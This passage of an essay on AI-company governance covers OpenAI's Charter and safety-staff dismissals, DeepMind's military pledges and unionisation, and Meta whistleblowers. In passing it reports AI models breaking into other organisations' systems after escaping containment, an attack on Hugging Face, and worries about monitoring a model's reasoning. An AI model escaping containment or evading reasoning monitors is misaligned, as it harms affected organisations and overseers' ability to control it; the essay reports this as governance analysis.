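However, the memorandum's list of changes that need the Foundation's approval or advance notice to the attorney general includes the PBC's mission but not the Charter. OpenAI could therefore rewrite the Charter, post the new version at the same web address and argue that it was still publishing the Charter as agreed. Bonta could answer that the memorandum refers to the October 2025 text. I expect most judges would find his reading more natural, but clearer drafting would have avoided the argument.

 

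### The stop-and-assist clause in late 2026

The clause's typical trigger is a rival having a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, which no longer seems remote. According to Not for Private Gain, Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that, he would presumably give OpenAI's closest rivals at least an even chance of doing the same by the end of 2028.

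The same forecast may not oblige OpenAI to stop, because the clause covers only a project that would build AGI first. Suppose OpenAI's leaders put Anthropic's chance of building AGI within two years at 80%, but expect to beat it by six months. OpenAI would owe Anthropic nothing under the clause, even though 80% is far above the Charter's example. If they instead expected Anthropic to finish six months ahead, the clause would apply. Whether the clause applies therefore depends on a private comparison between unreleased systems, and leaders who are confident of finishing first will never conclude that they have to stop.

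Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival, since OpenAI's directors considered putting it in charge in 2023. OpenAI could object that Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, after Anthropic accidentally left them in an environment without proper containment. Not for Private Gain considers OpenAI's Hugging Face incident more serious, so the objection would be awkward for OpenAI to raise. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Competing breaches the Charter only if the trigger has been met, and nobody outside can tell whether it has.

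Managers would make the first estimate, and the PBC's board would presumably have to approve a decision as large as whether to stop competing. The Charter puts the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", which is a good reason to treat it as a safety question. If it is one, the PBC's directors are allowed to consider only the mission, not shareholders' losses.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could then enforce part of the "stop" by halting releases. Its approval right also lets it block a plan, but the memorandum gives it no express power to make the PBC assist a competitor through a partnership that managers have not proposed.

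The Foundation's full board could go further and appoint PBC directors who were willing to help the rival. It gained a little independence on September 9, when Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined it without joining the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the settlement's first year, points out that even then only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the PBC's board. The other nine would have to overrule their own decision at the PBC.

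Only the attorneys general could realistically try to compel OpenAI to act from outside. Jennings has the better case, because Delaware's condition is that the PBC will use the Charter's principles, not merely publish them. Her office also says it represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". But she would need to show that a rival was trustworthy, close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and the two companies keep most of the evidence secret. A judge might order the directors to consider the clause properly, but seems much less likely to order OpenAI's engineers to help Anthropic, or to do so before the race was over.

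### Teams and safety leaders

While the wording was changing, OpenAI also broke up or reorganized several teams that worked on the mission and safety. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Achiam would lead the team.

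Closing the team took away the post from which Achiam had publicly reminded OpenAI of its duty to humanity during the dispute over subpoenas. It did not remove a formal check on anyone, because the team's job was to promote the mission. By August Achiam had left the company.

Other safety leaders left around the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Axios reports that Brockman publicly presented the summer's departures as a change in corporate focus, while an unnamed source called them an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The heads of revenue and operations also left, so the exits were not necessarily all protests. Neither Axios nor TNW, a technology news site, reports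 that any of these four people accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission, an accusation Leike more or less made in 2024.

The dispute over the Preparedness team is partly about wording. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. On August 18 a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

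Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. TNW fairly argues that risk specialists may have more influence when they sit beside the engineers. It also raises the concerns that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, and that the people who judge a model's risks now work in the teams that ship it.

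TNW seems to overstate the old team's role when it says that the team decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, a separate Safety Advisory Group is responsible for that decision.

### A narrower safety framework

The Preparedness Framework gave insiders something more concrete than the Charter to appeal to, but it was out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year and had last updated it in April 2025. The company had also said it would add safeguards before any model reached a critical level of capability, but it designated Astra, an unreleased model, as having critical cyber capabilities while those safeguards were still missing. On August 18, OpenAI promised to update the framework and said it was slowing its training in the meantime. It had also paused some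 of its work on Astra, so it was not ignoring the framework.

In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this one. Not for Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the first and lists several differences:

- The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches critical capability in certain fields. The newer framework leaves this out.
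- The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators. The newer one says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models that it releases.

The commitments backed by legal penalties were therefore the least demanding for OpenAI. The dismissals that autumn centred on outside evaluators and internal models, which the newer framework addresses only lightly.

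### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals.

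Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate separately, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Both men also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. This had become a sensitive subject. On September 1, The Information had published an article about a technique behind Astra that raised concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor the model.

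The three replied on October 8. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking the story to The Information and said that it had damaged their own work. They gave these accounts of what they had done:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts, which the company was still writing as the investigation went on. In a separate post he said that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
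- Balesni had been seeking commitments across AI companies to keep models monitorable. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang, who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove it, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

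They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had written that he believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

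It is hard to say who is right. The letter confirms that Korbak and Balesni dealt extensively with outsiders, that Balesni shared edited documents and that Wang opened an email she was not meant to see. OpenAI may have had real rules against some of this. But if Korbak's account of his dismissal is accurate, OpenAI assigned him to talk to METR and then fired him for how he did it, at a time when the rules were still changing. An employer can lawfully object to how someone shared information without objecting to the fact that they shared it. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened here without seeing the policies and the messages, and OpenAI has published neither. It may have ordinary legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but its silence leaves other staff unsure what they are allowed to do.

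### What the researchers appealed to

Korbak and two colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. The three asked OpenAI to keep its recent promises to outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back, and the Safety and Security Committee's published powers, which concern models, do not include reinstating staff.

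They mentioned OpenAI's mission several times but never cited the Charter. They relied most on a public commitment Altman had made less than a month earlier, on September 12, to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

The three researchers could have made a decent argument from the Charter. OpenAI promises in it to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" and expects sharing safety research to become more important. Korbak's work with METR fits that well. Balesni's attempt to stop companies racing towards models that nobody can monitor fits the Charter's warning about a race without time for precautions. The former employees who filed the 2025 brief had relied on the Charter because they were defending the structure it was part of. In October 2026 the three researchers wanted specific actions from managers, and a dated promise of access for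 evaluators is much easier to check than a general promise to cooperate.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it had not done so. Their letter may have made little difference, because Altman had promised the access before they wrote it.

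### What whistleblower law offered them

The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California partly filled that gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at the largest AI developers, and all three researchers probably qualified. Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

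The three would have difficulty relying on SB 53 because of who received the information. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate. METR is a private nonprofit and other AI companies are competitors, so the law mostly does not cover the communications that the letter defends.

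Their best claim would depend on what they had told their managers. If Korbak warned a superior that Astra's declining monitorability created a catastrophic danger, and OpenAI fired him partly for that, SB 53 could help him. The letter doesn't describe such a warning. Reporting that OpenAI was neglecting the Charter or the Preparedness Framework would not have been enough, because breaking either is not in itself a violation of SB 53.

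## Insider complaints at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that builds the Gemini models, is part of a company with shareholders. No charity has ever controlled it, so its staff never had a nonprofit board or an attorney general to appeal to. Since 2024, staff have accused Google of breaking its written principles, mostly over military work. Public accusations about catastrophic risk have been much rarer than at OpenAI.

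### The promises at the 2014 purchase

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to TechSpot, the deal came with a promise not to misuse AI research for military purposes. Google also reportedly agreed to an ethics board, though DeepMind would not reveal who sat on it. Neither company has published the contract, so employees who cite the military promise are relying on press reports. The founders who had made the deal were best placed to enforce the promise, but they now worked for Google. One of them, Demis Hassabis, ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he moved from chief executive to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

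DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence. One of their proposals was to give the laboratory the same legal structure as a nonprofit. According to The Verge Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, their reason was that such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google, which was paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn something from its research, rejected the idea. In 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. Two years later Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

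OpenAI's founders put a charity in control before they took investors' money. DeepMind's founders asked for a similar structure after they had sold the company to Google, which by then had little reason to agree.

### What Google ruled out in 2018

Google's AI Principles came out of a staff revolt. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google did not renew the contract. It published principles that included a list of four "Applications we will not pursue", which Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, describe:

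- weapons;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- uses that contravene international law and human rights.

Google's promise about weapons was easier to test than most of OpenAI's Charter, because it is simpler to find out whether a company builds weapons than whether a rival laboratory is "value-aligned". But Google had not ruled out all military work, and it sold general computing services that a military customer could use in many ways.

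That same year, Hassabis, the senior Google engineer Jeff Dean and DeepMind signed a separate pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Dean signed as individuals, so the pledge could still apply to them whatever Google did with its own principles.

### The 2024 letter

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed an internal letter dated May 16, 2024, asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. According to TIME, they said that selling DeepMind's technology to militaries engaged in warfare broke Google's AI rules. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that they also wanted a review of how military customers were using the technology and a new governance body.

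Much of the concern was about Project Nimbus, a 2021 deal worth $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Google said the work was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads". One signatory complained that Google's statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

The signatory had a point, because Google had described the purpose of the deal, while the letter was about what the customer might do with it. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from denying their services to particular parts of the Israeli government. If that is right, Google would have had trouble enforcing its principles against a customer who ignored them. The letter doesn't prove that anyone used DeepMind's models in a weapon, and its signatories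 were asking for a review partly because they couldn't find out.

Google did not drop the contracts or create the governance body. DeepMind's managers could not easily have done so themselves, since the contracts belonged to Google's cloud business.

### Google withdraws the pledges

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with, among other things, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a bit harsh, but the change did replace a ban with a description of a process, and a company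 can say it did its due diligence and still sell AI for weapons.

Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. He had earlier sold his company, reportedly on the condition that militaries would not use its work.

Google could rewrite its principles quickly and without anyone's permission, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure. Employees who had joined Google because of the old principles had no legal grounds for complaint.

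### The Pentagon contract of April 2026

Staff kept citing the deleted pledge. In early 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept broader military use of its models, more than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter asking their companies to refuse the same terms. According to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, the signatories objected to terms that could allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, endorsed the letter.

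Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon in April anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees had signed another open letter, this one asking the company to reject all classified work. In 2018, Google retreated from Project Maven after a petition with about seven times as many signatures. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar contracts, so Google could also reason that refusing would not keep AI out of the military.

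According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but should not use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. How much this restricts the Pentagon depends on what "appropriate" means. If a model picks targets and an officer approves each one after looking at it for five seconds, the Pentagon might call that appropriate oversight even if Google disagreed. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google had agreed that it could not veto uses and that it would change its safety filters at the government's request.

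After resigning, Turner (2026) described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He says he drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, and proposed that Dean head a body to review them. Over lunch, he tried to persuade Dean to use his influence. When that failed, he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did not address it before Google signed.

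Turner's main argument was about the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. In a shorter version for Transformer, he wrote that a pledge binds "even when it is personally costly" and that Dean should have threatened to leave. Elsewhere he said Hassabis could explain himself honestly, renounce the pledge or quit. Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles".

On the narrower question, Hassabis could argue that the pledge covers lethal autonomous weapons, and that a contract discouraging their unsupervised use does not obviously support them. Turner answers that Google gave up the power to find out about such use or object to it, which makes the contract's wording worth little. I think Turner has the stronger argument if his account of the terms is right. The claim that Dean could have stopped the deal is harder to defend. Turner infers from the contract's weakness that Dean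 never threatened to resign, and he calls this a guess.

Dean left Google in August to found a start-up. Turner added a note saying that Dean had kept his pledge by leaving, but conceded that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon.

Others were more explicit about why they left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) covered a Google director's resignation in June, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that multiple employees had publicly resigned over the deal. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, quit over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori, who objected to what Google was already doing, with researchers who had left AI companies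 because they feared AI might turn against humanity.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles. It probably does, but those principles no longer contained the promise that staff said it had broken.

### The union

Some DeepMind employees in Britain went beyond writing letters and sought union recognition. In May 2026, 98% of those who voted in a ballot of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed the bid. The voters had already joined the union, so the result is little guide to the views of other staff. Their demands included an end to military use of their AI, the return of the weapons pledge and an independent ethics body, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Google had reportedly promised DeepMind an ethics board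 twelve years earlier.

On May 20, Google declined to recognise the unions for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday", a spokesperson said. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that the company instead offered talks through a public mediation body. A union official accused managers of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

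On November 12 two unions applied to trigger a formal ballot through the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes between employers and unions. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify for membership. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the number at 1,200 and on December 1 described the vote as coming soon.

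Google would have to respect the result, which makes this the first DeepMind protest with a public authority behind it. But under British law, an employer has to bargain with a union recognised this way only about pay, hours and holiday, unless both sides agree to discuss more. The organisers also want employees to be able to refuse projects for ethical reasons. Even if they won the ballot, they would need Google's consent to negotiate about that, although a recognised union would be harder to ignore than 200 signatures.

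### Lifetime bans on criticism

Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her for life from criticising Google. Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clauses to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former employees, and it removed the part that continued after employment from new employees' contracts. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees want that part removed from old contracts too. Their request is reasonable, since current or future executives could still decide to enforce it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*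 (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who told the Post that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

OpenAI's exit agreements were more coercive in one respect, because they threatened departing employees' equity. No account of Google's contracts describes such a threat. DeepMind's employees had accepted their ban on criticism when they were hired, often years before they had any complaints.

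Staff also got their quickest result on this complaint. Google changed its standard contract within weeks of Liguori's interview. OpenAI had similarly changed its exit papers within days of Vox's first report.

### The missing Gemini safety report

Google had also made specific promises about dangerous AI. It made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most powerful models. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it was tested for safety.

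Anyone could use the model for free. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Days later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken its promises of 2023 and 2024. Google called this "inaccurate". It eventually published a six-page model card, which at least one governance expert found inadequate, Fortune reported.

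In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Hassabis, organised by PauseAI's British branch. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments and asked for a firm timetable for future safety reports. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies treated such promises as optional. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was one of the model's outside testers. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had earlier refused to confirm whether government agencies took part. The campaign therefore coincided with slightly more disclosure.

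Google's excuse that the model was experimental is weak, because a model that anyone can use poses the same risks whatever its developer calls it. If that label justified a delay, a company could put off its safety report for as long as it liked. But the critics' evidence was about late and thin reporting, and did not show that Google had skipped the tests or that Gemini was dangerous.

Outsiders led this complaint throughout. DeepMind's employees knew much more about the timing and results of the tests, but they played no visible part in the complaint.

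### Who could enforce each promise

| Complaint | Text invoked | Who could enforce it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contracts, 2024 | Google's AI Principles of 2018 | Google's managers | Google kept the contracts |
| Removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges, 2025 | The same principles | Nobody outside Google | The new text stands |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | White House and Seoul commitments | Nobody; both were voluntary | A model card after the release |
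| Pentagon contract, 2026 | The deleted pledge; the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons | Google's managers; the people who signed the pledge | Google signed, and several employees resigned |
| Union recognition, 2026 | British employment law, with the deleted pledge among the demands | The Central Arbitration Committee, on recognition only | Staff expect a ballot |
| Lifetime ban on criticism, 2026 | Employment contracts | British courts and tribunals | Google changed the terms for new staff |

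### Why fewer insiders warned of catastrophe

A few people from DeepMind have made accusations closer to those made at OpenAI. Two of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had worked at DeepMind. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate both for using AI in classified military work and for safely developing artificial superintelligence. But DeepMind has had no series of safety resignations comparable to OpenAI's in 2024.

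The wording of Google's promises probably explains much of this. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis, described the mission in August as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". It would be hard to show that anyone had violated that. Google never promised to stop competing with a safer rival, cap its investors' profits or give a safety team a fifth of its computing power. Its most specific promise was about weapons, and so are most of the public accusations. Clear wording helps, but employees still have to want to use it. The Seoul commitments were fairly specific and dealt directly with severe risks, yet employees left that complaint to politicians.

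Google might also handle technical concerns better in private. It says it has internal channels for raising safety concerns and protects people who use them, and a researcher who gets a dangerous release delayed has little reason to go to the press. There is little public evidence either way. The people who have described those channels were mostly complaining about military work, and they were dissatisfied with the response. Turner's proposal led to no change, and Liguori told Bloomberg that managers had encouraged staff to trust the leadership.

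The ban on criticism must have kept some people quiet, but it also applied to complaints about the military, and Liguori broke it. Confidentiality may matter more. The press had reported the Pentagon contract, so an employee could condemn it without revealing anything new. Someone worried about an unreleased model would usually have to disclose test results that Google has a legitimate interest in protecting, and could face a lawsuit even without the ban on criticism.

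DeepMind may also have given its safety staff less to complain about. Its leaders have not had a public falling-out like OpenAI's in November 2023, and nobody has reported a broken promise on the scale of the Superalignment compute pledge. But in August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose independence and access to the people building the models. If those fears prove right, DeepMind's staff will have a safety complaint like those at OpenAI, although Google has published no promise about where the team should belong in the company.

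## Insider complaints at Meta and xAI

Google's staff could quote a clear pledge about weapons, but no official had the power to enforce it. Meta's staff had no comparable mission to quote, because the company never put its AI work under a charitable purpose. Former Meta employees have still made accusations that regulators, investors and state attorneys general could act on, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle one resulting case. Musk's xAI had a legal duty to benefit the public when it started in 2023, but gave it up about a year later.

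### Haugen and the investors

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave reporters and officials a large collection of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Haugen went public on October 3 and said the company "chooses profit over safety". Jan Leike made much the same complaint about OpenAI in 2024.

Haugen had also filed eight complaints with the SEC. Just Security, a site about law and policy, explained that the SEC would ask whether Facebook had told investors something false that was important enough to affect their decisions, not whether it was wrong to put profits over people.

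Her complaint about teenagers is an example. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress he did not believe the company's platforms harmed children, but Facebook's own research had found that 13% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Haugen argued that investors needed to know this because families might leave if they found out, reducing advertising revenue, and governments might impose stricter rules. This was an indirect way to protect children, but it gave a regulator with enforcement powers a reason to investigate.

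Some of the complaints concerned AI, though not chatbots. One was about a 2018 change to the algorithm that ranks posts. Facebook told investors the change would limit divisive content, while its own staff projected that undoing it would cut misinformation by 30% to 50%. Another was about Zuckerberg's testimony that Facebook removed about 94% of hate speech. According to Haugen's documents, the figure was as low as 3% to 5%.

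Both hate speech figures could be accurate if they measured different things. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, 38 of which it found before anyone complained. Facebook would have found 95% of the removed messages itself while removing only 4% of the hate speech. An investor who heard only the 95% figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

The SEC can decide not to investigate and usually keeps its reviews private. Investors sued Meta themselves. Ohio's attorney general filed a suit in November 2021 on behalf of a state pension fund that had bought Meta shares. His complaint relied largely on Haugen's information, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. Meta responded that the statements he quoted were too general to support a fraud claim.

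In September 2024 the judge accepted this argument for some statements but let the case continue over others, including Meta's claim that it removes content that breaks its rules. BLB&G's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a case history by the investors' lawyers, describes the suit as in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. A sentence like the Charter's "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" might well have been too vague to pass the same test, but OpenAI's statements about its profit cap were specific enough to check.

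### Child safety and the states

The newspaper stories also prompted state attorneys general to investigate, and in 2023 a group of 29 states sued Meta in federal court. They accused it of designing features that made children use its apps compulsively and of misleading families about the risks. The states sued under consumer protection law and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts companies' collection of data on children under 13 without a parent's consent.

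The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, before Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who had heard Musk's case that spring. Meta had tried to stop a whistleblower from testifying. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that the court refused, calling the request an attempt "to eliminate a strong witness". Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that Meta had consistently put profits ahead of safety when designing its products.

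Meta settled eight days into the trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which include:

- a daily limit of two hours for users under 18, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block on their use between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- stronger checks on users' ages;
- an independent auditor with wide access to information, who can take concerns to the attorneys general;
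- a ban on further misleading statements about safety features.

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) quotes Meta as saying it was "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". Meta will pay over ten years, and about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms. Even the full amount comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The auditor may matter more than the money. Bonta's settlement with OpenAI ten months earlier relied mainly on meetings and advance notice.

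The judge approved the deal, so a court can now enforce these promises. Haugen's documents led to the newspaper stories, but she deserves only part of the credit, since the states had their own investigators and many other witnesses. The states did not need to show that Meta had betrayed a mission.

### The researchers who went to Congress

In May 2025, six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents about the dangers of Meta's products, including virtual reality headsets, smart glasses and Instagram. They said the company had suppressed research into the risks to children. In one 2023 exchange, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher not to collect data showing that children used its headsets, "due to regulatory concerns". Under COPPA, knowing that a user is under 13 can create legal duties, which can give a company a reason to avoid collecting such data.

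Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified publicly at a Senate hearing that September. Sattizahn later gave evidence in New Mexico's case against Meta. In March 2026, the jury found that the company had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million.

Two others, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, had stayed anonymous and kept their jobs. Meta told DeFriez in January 2026 that it was dismissing him, and it dismissed Sevedge in May. In a letter to the Senate, which Grassley (2026) attached to his own letter to Meta, their lawyers call the dismissals illegal retaliation. They say both men had excellent reviews and that each was the only person on his team to lose his job. DeFriez's manager had told him that human resources had been monitoring him for seven months because he complained about internal censorship.

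Meta told DeFriez that a reorganisation had eliminated his role. The lawyers have to show that Meta knew who the anonymous researchers were, and their evidence is mixed. They say Meta could have identified the men from records of who opened which files, but also that it was still trying to get Sattizahn to name them in November 2025 and to confirm their identities in February 2026, after it had told DeFriez he was losing his job. Meta may have already known and wanted proof. If it didn't know, that would weaken the claim of retaliation for talking to Congress, at least for DeFriez, though Meta could still have punished him for his internal complaints.

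Grassley asked Meta to respond by August 5. He also complained that the company had not fully answered his April 2025 letter about another whistleblower, Sarah Wynn-Williams.

### Wynn-Williams's gag order

Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at Facebook until the company fired her in 2017. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, which described Zuckerberg's efforts to win over Chinese officials and accused executives of misconduct. The next month she told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to silence the party's critics on Meta's platforms. Her accusations are mostly about politics and the workplace, not AI.

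In her severance agreement, she promised not to disparage the company and to settle disputes by private arbitration. Within days of the book's publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that she did not attend the hearing and that the order did not bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach. Wynn-Williams received $780,000 when she left, so sixteen breaches would cost her more than that. She sued in June 2026 to overturn the arbitration order and the agreement, which she says she signed under duress. She also says Meta sent people to photograph her at public events where she said nothing about the company.

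Meta called the book "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims". In her *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) says Meta "does not and cannot deny the truth" of what she disclosed, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement. But an arbitrator may not need to decide who is right, because a promise not to disparage a company can cover even true statements.

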